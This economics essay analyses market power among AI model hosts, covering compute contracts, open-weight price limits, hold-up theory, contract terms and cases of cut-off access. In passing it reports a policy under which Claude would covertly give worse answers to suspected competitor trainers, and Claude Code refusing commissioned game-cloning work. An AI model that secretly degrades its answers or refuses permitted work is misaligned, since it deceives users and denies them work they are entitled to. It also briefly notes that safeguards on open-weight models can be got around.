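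The sum due in the first year is slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Part of it will go to Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure. Nolan reports that Anthropic Direct will replace expensive short-term rentals as it opens.

Contracts like these make entry harder, since a newcomer has to take whatever capacity is left and pay more for it. They are also risky for the hosts that sign them. If demand falls short, a host still has to pay for its chips, and accepting any fee that covers the electricity is better than leaving them idle. This could start a price war among the existing hosts.

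Cloud companies also invest in developers. In April 2026 Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new equity to Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. Google supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it through Gemini. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

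INET's *Neural Network Effects*, Anton Korinek's summary of his work with Jai Vipra, warns that such partners could deny rival developers the computing they need. Anthropic has so far had the opposite experience. Its partners helped it become one of the largest developers in the world with almost no data centres of its own, and even SpaceX, a direct competitor, chose to rent chips to Anthropic rather than keep them for itself. The risk is greater for a developer that no cloud company has invested in, and it would grow for Anthropic if SpaceX found a better use for the chips.

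### How crowded the frontier is

Narayanan and Kapur expect the frontier to stay competitive despite these costs, and recent counts support them. The OECD counted the developers whose models offered the best quality at some price. That number rose from two to eight in about three years, and a model usually kept its place for only a few months. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47.

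The eight developers with the best model at some price may not all have models that can do the hardest work, because a cheap, mediocre model can be the best available for the money. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is a better guide to which models are most capable. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155, with overlapping margins of error. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 152. So four American companies had nearly equal models in the spring, which is more than Bertrand's argument requires but far fewer than 47.

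Konwinski would call even this a "permissioned frontier", because researchers can reach it only through a handful of private companies. This complaint is different from one about high prices, since four companies may compete fiercely for a shoe shop's business while all refusing to let outsiders study how their models work.

### If AI speeds up AI research

A close race could still end quickly. INET describes an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the leading developer uses its AI to build the next generation sooner, then uses that generation to build the one after. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that this loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

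Even a modest speedup in research from AI could widen the gap between developers. Suppose one developer is four months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to triple the speed of its research. Over the next four months, the leader makes a year's worth of ordinary progress while the follower continues at the old speed. The follower then reaches the same point and speeds up too. It is still four months behind by the calendar, but its model is now a year of ordinary progress behind the leader's, so customers would notice a difference three times as large as before. In general, if research becomes s times as fast, a lead of L months becomes a gap of L × s months of ordinary progress.

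Three more things must happen for the leader to pull away for good. Its AI must take over the work that slows research most, which may include deciding what to try as well as writing code. Each generation of AI must speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The leader must also keep its methods secret, even though staff change jobs and rivals can learn a good deal from the answers of any model on sale.

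A limited supply of chips would slow the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Research agents can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running them takes computing power, and experiments already use most of the research computing at the companies Denain and Wu studied. Epoch AI points out that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can't keep growing faster than the world's total. For them to keep quadrupling it every year, the world would have to more than double its annual spending on AI infrastructure each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. AI could also find ways to learn more from each experiment, so the chip shortage would slow progress but not stop it.

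These obstacles fit Narayanan and Kapur's view that no company will use AI to leave the others behind. But a company can charge more with only a temporary lead if customers will pay for it, and the L × s calculation suggests that a few months might be enough.

### Models kept off the market

Everything so far assumes that developers sell their best models, but in 2026 they didn't always. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview without putting it on general sale. The model was unusually good at attacking software. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared several models on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview captured 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 38%, though GPT-5.5 beat Mythos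 Preview on another set of hacking challenges. Epoch AI's data also lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a research system announced in May, as unreleased.

Developers can also restrict what customers do with a model. Anthropic adopted a policy under which Claude might have given worse answers, without notice, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. It withdrew the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks Anthropic's mistake was to assume it had the right to make that decision.

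The OECD warns that selective access could help large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance, which would have better agents than their smaller competitors could buy at any price.

A developer that keeps its best model for itself can use the agent in its own business and collect the price p that final customers pay, instead of the fee f that deployers pay. If the model designs drugs or trades shares better than anyone else's, competition among hosts does not limit that income, because other hosts have nothing equivalent to offer.

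A company with nearly $70 billion in commitments due within a year can't easily leave its most attractive product unsold, unless it earns more from using the model than from renting it out. Safety was a plausible reason to hold back Mythos Preview, given how good it was at hacking. If a developer withheld a model for purely commercial reasons, that would be a stronger sign that developers were moving from renting out their models to using them themselves.

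### How far behind open-weight models are

Customers who can't get a frontier model, or don't want to pay for one, can use an open-weight model instead. Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by the time since a closed model first performed as well. Their results vary a good deal. The table includes an assessment by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported by The Decoder, and several findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

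| Who measured, and what | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index, January–May 2026 | Best available | 4 |
| CAISI, overall, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, overall, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | Best available | About 7 |
| CAISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| AISI, hacking, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 |
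| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The choice of test explains part of the variation. Developers can prepare their models for a public benchmark, on purpose or by accident, but not for one whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on the public ones and 8–10 months on the private ones. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. When CAISI tested it on a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

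After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some people declared the race over. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, CAISI gave K3 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 21% but well below GPT-5.5's score from the spring. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks may have favored K3, and a lag of several months still looks more likely than one of weeks.

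A lag in months also does not show how much better the leading model is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind on one widely used index because it matched GPT-5.4. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60. These comparisons also tend to leave out models that developers have not released, so the gap to the best existing model is probably larger.

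### What open weights do to prices

An open-weight model limits what a frontier host can charge even if there is only one frontier host. How tight the limit is depends on the work. Let f₀ be the fee for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, q₀ the share of tickets it resolves, and q the share that the frontier agent resolves. Staff handle the failures, at $3 a ticket. The most a deployer will pay the frontier host for each ticket is then

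f = f₀ + (q − q₀) × $3.

Suppose the open-weight agent costs 6 cents a ticket and resolves 90% of them, while the frontier agent resolves 96%. The frontier host can charge up to 24 cents a ticket, which is four times the price of the open-weight agent but far below the $2.80 that a single host could charge in the earlier example. Now suppose the tickets are difficult insurance disputes, of which the open-weight agent resolves 20% and the frontier agent 90%. The limit rises to $2.16, so the open-weight agent does little to hold down the price the deployer pays. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of wrong answers, which would raise both limits if the frontier agent made fewer mistakes.

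Discounts vary as much as the lags do. The cheap Chinese model that Garicano and Saa-Requejo chose sold for about a twentieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared the more capable open-weight models with GPT-5.2, assuming nine tokens read for every one written, and found the median only 15% cheaper. A customer who needs nearly the best model therefore saves much less than the headline comparisons suggest.

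Even so, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD, which attributes part of the drop to open models. The saving per task is smaller because agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and heavy users' bills may rise.

Good figures on how use is divided among models are hard to find. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies, which include the main publishers of open weights, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates how much people use their models. If they charge a fifth of the price, a tenth of the revenue would mean half as many tokens, and they earn nothing directly when somebody else runs a model they have published. An open-weight model also doesn't need a large share of use to hold prices down, because customers who can credibly threaten to switch to it get much of the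 benefit without switching.

The limit depends on companies continuing to publish good models for free. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, about half of what it spent on research computing in the twelve months to June of that year. Investors have been willing to cover the difference, and Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in its first six months as a public company. But Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus are available only through an API, although both companies had published the weights of earlier models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose a publicly funded open model, which would make the limit less dependent on such decisions.

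### Renting or owning

Anyone may run an open-weight model on their own machines, but this is economical only for heavy users. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 provided as much computing power as 1.74 million H100s, or about 917,000 per gigawatt. At that ratio, each H100-equivalent costs about $41,400 to build and equip and $980 a year to run. Spread over five years, the two costs come to $1.06 an hour.

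Denain and Wu assume that renting such a chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. Owning is cheaper than renting at $3.00 if the chip is busy more than 35% of the time, and cheaper than renting at $1.50 if it is busy more than 71% of the time. If the owner wants a 10% annual return on the money, owning costs $1.36 an hour, and the two thresholds rise to 45% and 91%. These figures are rough because they combine estimates for different kinds of chip, but they show why a cloud company with thousands of customers can profit from chips that a single customer would leave idle.

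Most deployers buy inference by the token rather than renting chips. Suppose the support firm from the earlier example bought a server with eight H100-equivalents at the same unit cost. It would pay about $331,000 for the server, which works out to roughly $6,200 a month over five years with running costs included. The table shows how many tickets a month the firm would need before the server cost less than a rented agent. It uses the earlier fee of 30 cents a ticket for a frontier model, and assumes 3 cents a ticket for a hosted open-weight model and $10,000 a month for someone to look after the server.

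| Rented alternative | Break-even, server only | Break-even, with staff |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, 30 cents a ticket | 20,600 tickets | 53,900 tickets |
| Hosted open-weight model, 3 cents a ticket | 206,000 tickets | 539,000 tickets |

The firm handles 10,000 tickets a month, so it should rent. The second row is the fairer comparison, because the firm could rent the same open-weight model that its server would run. At 206,000 tickets a month and 63,000 tokens each, the server would also have to process about 4,900 tokens per second around the clock, and customers don't write in that evenly. A small firm would pay more for chips and electricity than the operator of a gigawatt site, which raises the break-even further.

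Some models wouldn't fit on the server. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of twenty H200s, a later Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100, and processing tickets would require additional memory.

So open weights spread control of models but do little to spread ownership of compute. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the developer can't stop the agent, but the cloud company still can. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the tests, change the model halfway through or switch it off. Intercom used another developer's open weights for Apex, the model behind Fin. That developer can't withdraw them, but the data and processing are still on Amazon's computers.

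People who run an open-weight model themselves don't depend on its developer, and CAISI notes that they can also get around the developer's safeguards, whatever the model refuses to do when first published. Governments worried about hacking may therefore try to limit the release of the same models that hold down frontier prices.

### Mainframes and personal computers

The "PC era" of AI that Raskar predicts would end this dependence on rented machines. The reasoning, as MIT Sloan reports it, is that computing gets cheaper so quickly that individuals and small organisations will soon be able to afford what only large companies can afford now. Boaz Barak's *All Watched Over* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. The hobbyists of the 1970s wanted small, cheap machines to replace IBM's mainframes, and they got them. Barak argues that AI is moving in the opposite direction,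 because the known way to make a model more intelligent is to use more computing, data and power.

Over time, a given level of ability becomes available on smaller machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. But the most capable models need ever larger data centres, and OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. Kimi K3 is a sign that open-weight models now need larger data centres too.

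Which of the two matters more depends on the work. A model that could handle late parcels last year can still handle them next year on cheaper hardware, and eventually the shoe shop could run it on its own computer. But a bank trying to find flaws in its software before an attacker does will get little use from a year-old model if the attacker has a new one. Competitive work like this will probably stay in large data centres as long as bigger models are better.

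Memory supply also limits how soon frontier agents could become as common as Raskar expects. According to Epoch AI, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Even 171 million would be only about one frontier agent for every 48 people, so nearly all of Raskar's billions or trillions of agents would have to be small ones.

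Personal computers are also only a partly encouraging precedent. They reached hundreds of millions of desks, yet Microsoft and Intel took much of the industry's profit, and a lot of computing later moved back into the data centres of a few cloud companies. Barak worries that the few parties able to afford the largest AI systems might capture all their value, though he thinks people and legislators can still prevent it. But an expensive system doesn't necessarily earn its owner much. Few people could afford to build a railway, for example, and many who did went bankrupt.

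## What the host can do after an agent is deployed

After a deployer rents an agent, the host can still raise its price, make it refuse work it used to do, or shut it down. The comments under Barnett's post on concentrated AI include a short argument about how much control this gives the host.

### Whether control follows hosting

Barnett treated control of AI as separate from developing and providing it. One commenter replied that the three form a chain, because whoever holds the hardware or the software can cut everyone else off. The commenter expected this to happen once AI began to advance very quickly, and asked what would stop a company with that kind of access from controlling the AI.

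Barnett answered with the example of rented servers. Amazon has the final say over the servers it rents out, but it needs its customers' money and can't use all those machines itself, so in practice it lets customers run what they like. Contracts and law could protect customers further, much as they protect money in a bank account. Barnett also thought the AIs might resist a host that broke its obligations. If OpenAI did manage to take over every AI it hosts without ruining its business, Barnett would still distinguish hosting from control and would conclude that people had misjudged who was in control.

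The commenter is right about what hosts are able to do. Whether they override their customers depends on whether they would gain more than they would lose in revenue, damages and reputation. Overriding all customers at once would be ruinous today, since a host like Anthropic couldn't meet its spending commitments without them. Barnett's argument would fail if a host came to earn more by using its chips for its own research or trading than by renting them out.

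The host's need for revenue also does little to protect a single small customer. Anthropic has about 40 million of them and would hardly notice losing one. Customers are protected as a group, but the shoe shop has to rely on contracts and law.

Barnett's comparisons slightly understate the hosts' power. A bank that closes an account must hand over the balance, but a customer who loses a hosted agent keeps only the agent's past work. Amazon doesn't decide what the software on a rented server does, whereas a developer can change an agent's behaviour by retraining the model, so it can redirect an agent without stopping it.

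### Residual control rights and hold-up

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), built a theory of ownership on the fact that no contract covers everything. The rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open are called residual control rights, and they normally belong to whoever owns the asset. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) restates the theory and applies it to AI.

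The theory explains a problem called hold-up. Suppose a firm spends $600,000 building a claims-handling business around one host's agent. Over its life, the business will bring in $1,000,000 after all expenses other than the initial $600,000 and the host's fee. Serving it will cost the host $100,000. The project is worth doing, since it leaves $300,000 for the firm and the host to share.

Once the firm has spent the $600,000, however, the host can demand a higher fee. If they can't agree, the firm can move what it has built to another host and keep $200,000 of value, while the original host gets nothing. Staying together is therefore worth $700,000 more to them than parting ($1,000,000 − $100,000 − $200,000). If they split that evenly, the firm ends up with $200,000 + $350,000 = $550,000. That is $50,000 less than it spent, so a firm that expects this won't start the project, even though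 the project is profitable overall.

More generally, let R be what the business brings in, k the host's cost, and B what the firm could rescue by leaving. After bargaining, the firm has

B + ½(R − k − B) = ½(R − k + B).

With these numbers, the firm recovers its $600,000 only if B is at least $300,000. If moving were easier and B were $700,000, the firm would get $800,000, a profit of $200,000, and the host would make $100,000. The host would also be better off, because a firm that didn't expect to recover its $600,000 wouldn't build the business. Hosts therefore have a reason to make leaving easy, at least while they are still looking for customers.

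The even split comes from applying the Shapley value, the rule Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use to divide gains, to two parties. The assumption that the host can single the firm out is more doubtful. A host that sells tokens at posted prices can't raise the fee for one trapped customer without raising it for everyone, including customers who are free to leave. This protects the trapped customer, but a host can get around it by negotiating prices with each customer or by charging according to results.

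Brynjolfsson and Hitzig illustrate the theory with a café franchise. If the local manager owns the shop and the ovens, learning what the neighbourhood likes also raises what she could earn if she left the franchise. If the franchiser owns them, she would leave with nothing, so she has less reason to make the effort. When only the manager can hold the local knowledge, it is more efficient for her to own the shop and the ovens too.

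They expect AI to weaken this case for local ownership by turning what people know into data that a head office can hold. Hosted agents could have a similar effect. A support manager's sense of which complaints are serious becomes a written procedure, and the host stores the agent's memory of past cases on its own computers.

In their model, central ownership is certain to produce more in total if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which a manager's effort yields more when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α is the share of that effort's yield the manager could get alone. If α is 0.2, joint direction must raise the yield by more than 60%. If α is zero, any gain is enough. By analogy, if a deployer becomes unable to produce anything without its host, the case for the host to take over the whole business is stronger. But the condition only concerns total output, so the deployer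 could still lose from the takeover.

### What the contracts allow

Two large hosts, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish the contracts they offer to businesses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a tracking page, still showed that date in October 2026. OpenAI's general services agreement dates from May 2025. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* covers a newer version, in force since January 2026, with the same ownership of outputs, cap on damages and binding minimum commitments. The US government's purchasing agency approved its own version of the OpenAI agreement in April 2026.

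| | Anthropic | OpenAI, general (May 2025) | OpenAI, US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer agrees | Only if the customer agrees |
| Ban on competing | No competing products or services, no training of competing models, no unapproved resale | No use of outputs to develop competing models | Same as the general version |
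| Notice of new list prices | 30 days | 14 days | No clause allowing posted changes |
| Suspension for breaking the host's policies | Yes | Yes | No, only for legal reasons or security emergencies |
| Usual cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

Anthropic's ban on competing is much broader than OpenAI's, and it expands as Anthropic enters new markets. A company selling legal software built on Claude wasn't competing with Anthropic until Anthropic released a legal product. Under a strict reading, that company could now be in breach even if it has changed nothing. Anthropic, as the host, decides whether to approve exceptions.

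Anthropic may also end the contract without a reason, or change its terms, on 30 days' notice. Customers may leave at any time. Anthropic may suspend a customer sooner if serving that customer would cause a "material increase in the cost" of the service, which could apply to any heavy user during a chip shortage. The terms explicitly give Anthropic most of what Grossman and Hart call residual control rights.

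OpenAI's general agreement is more stable in some respects. With a few exceptions, neither side can leave before the agreed term ends unless the other breaches the contract or fails financially. One exception lets the customer leave if an update makes the service materially worse, but the customer must decide within five business days. A customer that committed to a minimum amount of spending can't cancel that commitment, and any unpaid balance of it usually falls due at once if the contract ends early.

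Damages would seldom cover the loss of a business. The support firm from the earlier example pays 30 cents a ticket for 10,000 tickets a month, or $36,000 a year, and takes in $360,000 a year from its customers. If its host broke the contract, the firm could normally recover no more than the $36,000, and nothing for lost profits. Anthropic's terms exclude all liability for a suspension.

The promises about data have exceptions too. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic may designate certain models as "Covered Models" and then keep and review what customers send to them, even if it had agreed to keep nothing. Customers who want to use those models must accept this. The clause is for safety reviews and doesn't lift the ban on training.

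Deployers who reach their customers through the host's own storefront have the weakest position. OpenAI's *Plugin terms* let the company remove any outside app from its services at any time for any reason, and its *Service terms* let it do the same to custom versions of ChatGPT without notice.

### When hosts have used these powers

Windsurf makes a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, with less than a week's notice, according to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other companies, but not enough on short notice. It removed free users' direct access to Claude and offered Google's Gemini at a 25% discount.

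A few days later, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf and it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and by 16 July all Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude's newer models. That timing suggests OpenAI's planned purchase mattered more than the shortage.

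OpenAI did something similar a year later. In August 2026 it announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, another coding tool, on 12 November, because Elon Musk's SpaceX had bought it. OpenAI said it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). OpenAI and Musk already had a history of hostility. He had sued the company over its nonprofit mission and lost before a jury earlier that year, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Cursor had eleven weeks to prepare, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that it was already offering Grok 4.5, a model built with its new owner's AI division.

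In both cases the trouble came from an actual or expected change of owner. Hosts therefore have influence over who can buy their customers. One of Anthropic's rivals may pay less for a start-up that depends on Claude, because the start-up could lose access to Claude after the sale.

Another dispute concerned tools that other companies had built on Claude. Anthropic sells subscriptions for a flat monthly fee, which for heavy users is much cheaper than paying by the token. Early in 2026, many subscribers connected their accounts to OpenClaw, a program that can keep an agent working day and night. *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a timeline of what followed. Anthropic changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several similar tools suddenly stopped working. It did not amend its terms to match until mid-February. On 4 April it announced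 a general ban on third-party agents, citing "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. By one estimate, more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time. In June Anthropic announced a separate monthly allowance for such uses and withdrew it two hours later.

By July a subscriber could use at least some outside tools again, but Anthropic billed that use by the token, according to Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*. The strain was probably real, since a flat fee doesn't cover an agent that runs around the clock. But people who use Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, pay a lower rate than people who prefer a competitor's tool. The company that makes the competing tool therefore has to compete with its own supplier, which sets both prices.

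Hosts can also change what an agent will do. Around the end of October 2026, Claude Code began refusing to help recreate existing games. Developers complained to Constantin (2026, *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*) that the rule also blocked work commissioned by clients, with no exemption. Anthropic soon relaxed the rule, and Claude now offers to build an original game in the same genre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. A studio whose agent is restricted this way still owns everything the agent has produced, but it loses some of its power to direct the agent, at least for a while. In this case, complaints seem to have helped studios more than their contracts did.

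Governments can also use the host's power. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by pausing both for everyone. More than a hundred technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A single order to one company led to every customer losing access to the models, which supports the commenter's view of where the off switch is, although Barnett had allowed for governments taking control.

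These cases are a poor guide to how often hosts act against their customers, because Windsurf and Cursor are well known and a shoe shop that lost its agent would probably not make the news. None of the companies involved went out of business as a result. But hosts have now cut off a prospective rival, changed their terms after the fact and withdrawn a model overnight, so deployers have to plan for all three.

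Hosts are also starting to compete with deployers. Anthropic's Claude Code competes with Windsurf and Cursor, and Spellbook, an Anthropic customer, has already lost some business because of Anthropic's legal product. Narayanan and Kapur expect more of this because they see little lasting profit in selling tokens. They also cite a prediction by the researcher Nathan Lambert that leading developers will let their API businesses decline to protect their more profitable products. A deployer in one of those markets would then lose its supplier even if it had no dispute with the host.

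### How a deployer becomes locked in

On the first day, the support firm may be able to switch hosts just by changing its settings. Switching gets harder as the firm uses its agent.

After a few months, the agent's memory holds past conversations, notes on difficult customers and an index of the firm's documents. The firm owns this data, but another host's agent may not be able to use it in the same form. The firm also writes refund procedures around the agent and connects it to the payment system, a setup it would have to test again with another agent. Its staff learn how this product behaves and may forget how to answer tickets without it. The firm then signs a contract with a minimum spend in return for a discount.

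Each of these lets the host charge a little more before the firm leaves. If leaving costs S and the firm expects to handle N more tickets, it will accept an extra fee of up to S ÷ N per ticket. At 10,000 tickets a month over two years, N is 240,000. The costs below are invented.

| What the firm would have to replace or write off | Cost | Extra fee per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and document indexes | $12,000 | 5 cents |
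| Procedures, connections and tests | $60,000 | 25 cents |
| Staff skills | $24,000 | 10 cents |
| Unspent minimum commitment | $24,000 | 10 cents |
| Total | $120,000 | 50 cents |

In the earlier example with several competing hosts, the fee was 10 cents and the host kept $500 a month. It could now charge 60 cents and keep $5,500, about 14% of the surplus instead of 1%, even though the models are just as interchangeable. Customers may get part of that gain in advance, because a host that expects to earn an extra $120,000 from a firm later has a reason to attract it with a low price now. Flat subscriptions sold below cost may be an example. But customers who don't foresee the later price when they sign up won't bargain for the discount.

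Microsoft bundles its Copilot assistant with its office software, and Google does the same with Gemini. The assistant then seems free, so a separate host has to compete with a price of zero. Narayanan and Kapur point out that this favours Microsoft and Google over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no office suite to bundle an agent with.

Long contracts are also becoming more common. In January 2026 the business-software company ServiceNow signed a three-year agreement with OpenAI that reportedly includes a revenue commitment (SiliconANGLE, *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapur doubt that contracts alone will keep big customers for long, because experienced buyers will insist on being able to leave.

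They take habits more seriously. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to its personality protested until OpenAI brought it back. Customers also tend to stay with an adviser they trust when they can't judge the quality of the work even afterwards, as with strategic advice. A cheaper competitor then finds it hard to prove that it is just as good.

They think the "digital worker", an agent that works in every team and learns how the organisation really operates, would tie a business to its host most tightly. They describe Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major AI company. Unless a business could take the agent's knowledge to another host, it would lose too much by dropping the agent, so they expect businesses to resist the idea.

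Much of this hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's shop for custom versions of ChatGPT never became popular, and Claude's plugins offer too little to keep anyone from leaving. The data that would keep customers mostly sits with older software companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP, which don't want to hand it over. So the 50 cents in the table is better read as a possible target for hosts than as what they charge now.

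### Charging for results

The price per token is the same whether an agent uses the tokens to settle a $2 complaint or a $200,000 lawsuit. If a host could charge for the result instead, it could take more from the customers who gain most.

Suppose a host has two deployers that can't easily leave. Each needs 10,000 tasks a month, with the same number of tokens per task. A task is worth $2 to one and $3.50 to the other. If the host must charge both the same price, its best price is $2 a task, which brings in $40,000 a month. At $3.50, it would lose the first customer and bring in only $35,000. If it can instead charge each customer 90% of what the task is worth to that customer, it brings in $18,000 + $31,500 = $49,500. Its share of the $55,000 total value rises from 73% to 90%. Charging for results also removes the protection of posted prices, since each customer pays according to what the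 task is worth to it.

Hosts can price this way only once customers are locked in. If both deployers could switch freely, competition would push the price towards cost, as it does with tokens. Narayanan and Kapur therefore treat this kind of pricing as something hosts can exploit once customers depend on them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that revenue should "scale with the value of intelligence".

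Results are hard to measure, however. Fin's 99 cents per resolved conversation is about as simple as such a price can be, and even that can be gamed. A customer can save money by putting three questions into one ticket, and the host can earn more by closing tickets it hasn't solved. A fee based on savings is harder to set, because somebody has to estimate what the work would have cost without the agent. And if sales rise after a shop starts using an agent, a new advertisement or the weather may have caused part of the increase.

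Whoever counts usage or results has an advantage. OpenAI's general agreement already requires customers to accept OpenAI's calculation of their usage. A customer can roughly check a token count, but to count results the host would need to see deep inside the customer's business, which model companies mostly can't do yet. Narayanan and Kapur think counting results would become manageable if model companies' agents moved into systems of record, the databases where a business keeps its official accounts and customer files. That move would also make the agents harder to replace.

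Deployers may still prefer to pay for results, because the host then bears the cost of failure. Intercom's customers, for example, paid nothing toward its early losses on Fin.

### What weakens a host's power

Routing tools let a business write its software once and send each request to whichever model it chooses. They make switching between models easy, though they don't transfer an agent's memory or retest its procedures. They can also let people use a company's product with another company's model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* describes developers who run Anthropic's coding tool on cheaper models, including OpenAI's. Those developers are attached to Claude Code, but Anthropic doesn't collect their token fees.

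If a deployer keeps its procedures, test cases and the agent's memory in a form that another agent can read, it has less to rebuild when it moves. In the hold-up example, this raises B, what the firm could recover by leaving. The firm benefits even if it stays, because a better alternative improves its share in every negotiation. But it has to pay to keep everything portable early on, when the host is still offering discounts and nobody expects a dispute.

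A second supplier helps only if it has spare capacity. Windsurf had other sources of Claude but still had to ration it, because those suppliers couldn't add enough capacity within a week. Amazon and Google also sell Claude from their own clouds, which protects customers if Anthropic's servers fail. This protects them less if Anthropic raises its prices, because Anthropic's rates apply there too. An open-weight model gives firmer protection for work it can do well enough, because its developer can't withdraw it.

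Large customers can negotiate. The American government's version of the OpenAI agreement removes OpenAI's right to suspend service for breaches of its policies. It also requires OpenAI to keep working while the two sides settle a dispute, and to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service. Each change takes a residual control right from the host. A shoe shop could not get such terms itself, but it might benefit indirectly if it buys its agent through a company as large as Salesforce.

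Competition law offers limited help. American courts seldom force a company to supply a rival, and they normally ask first whether it has monopoly power. Monopoly power would be hard to show while four developers have nearly equal models. Narayanan and Kapur complain that the American and British competition authorities have so far looked mainly at chips, data centres and models, although lock-in develops in the products built on them.

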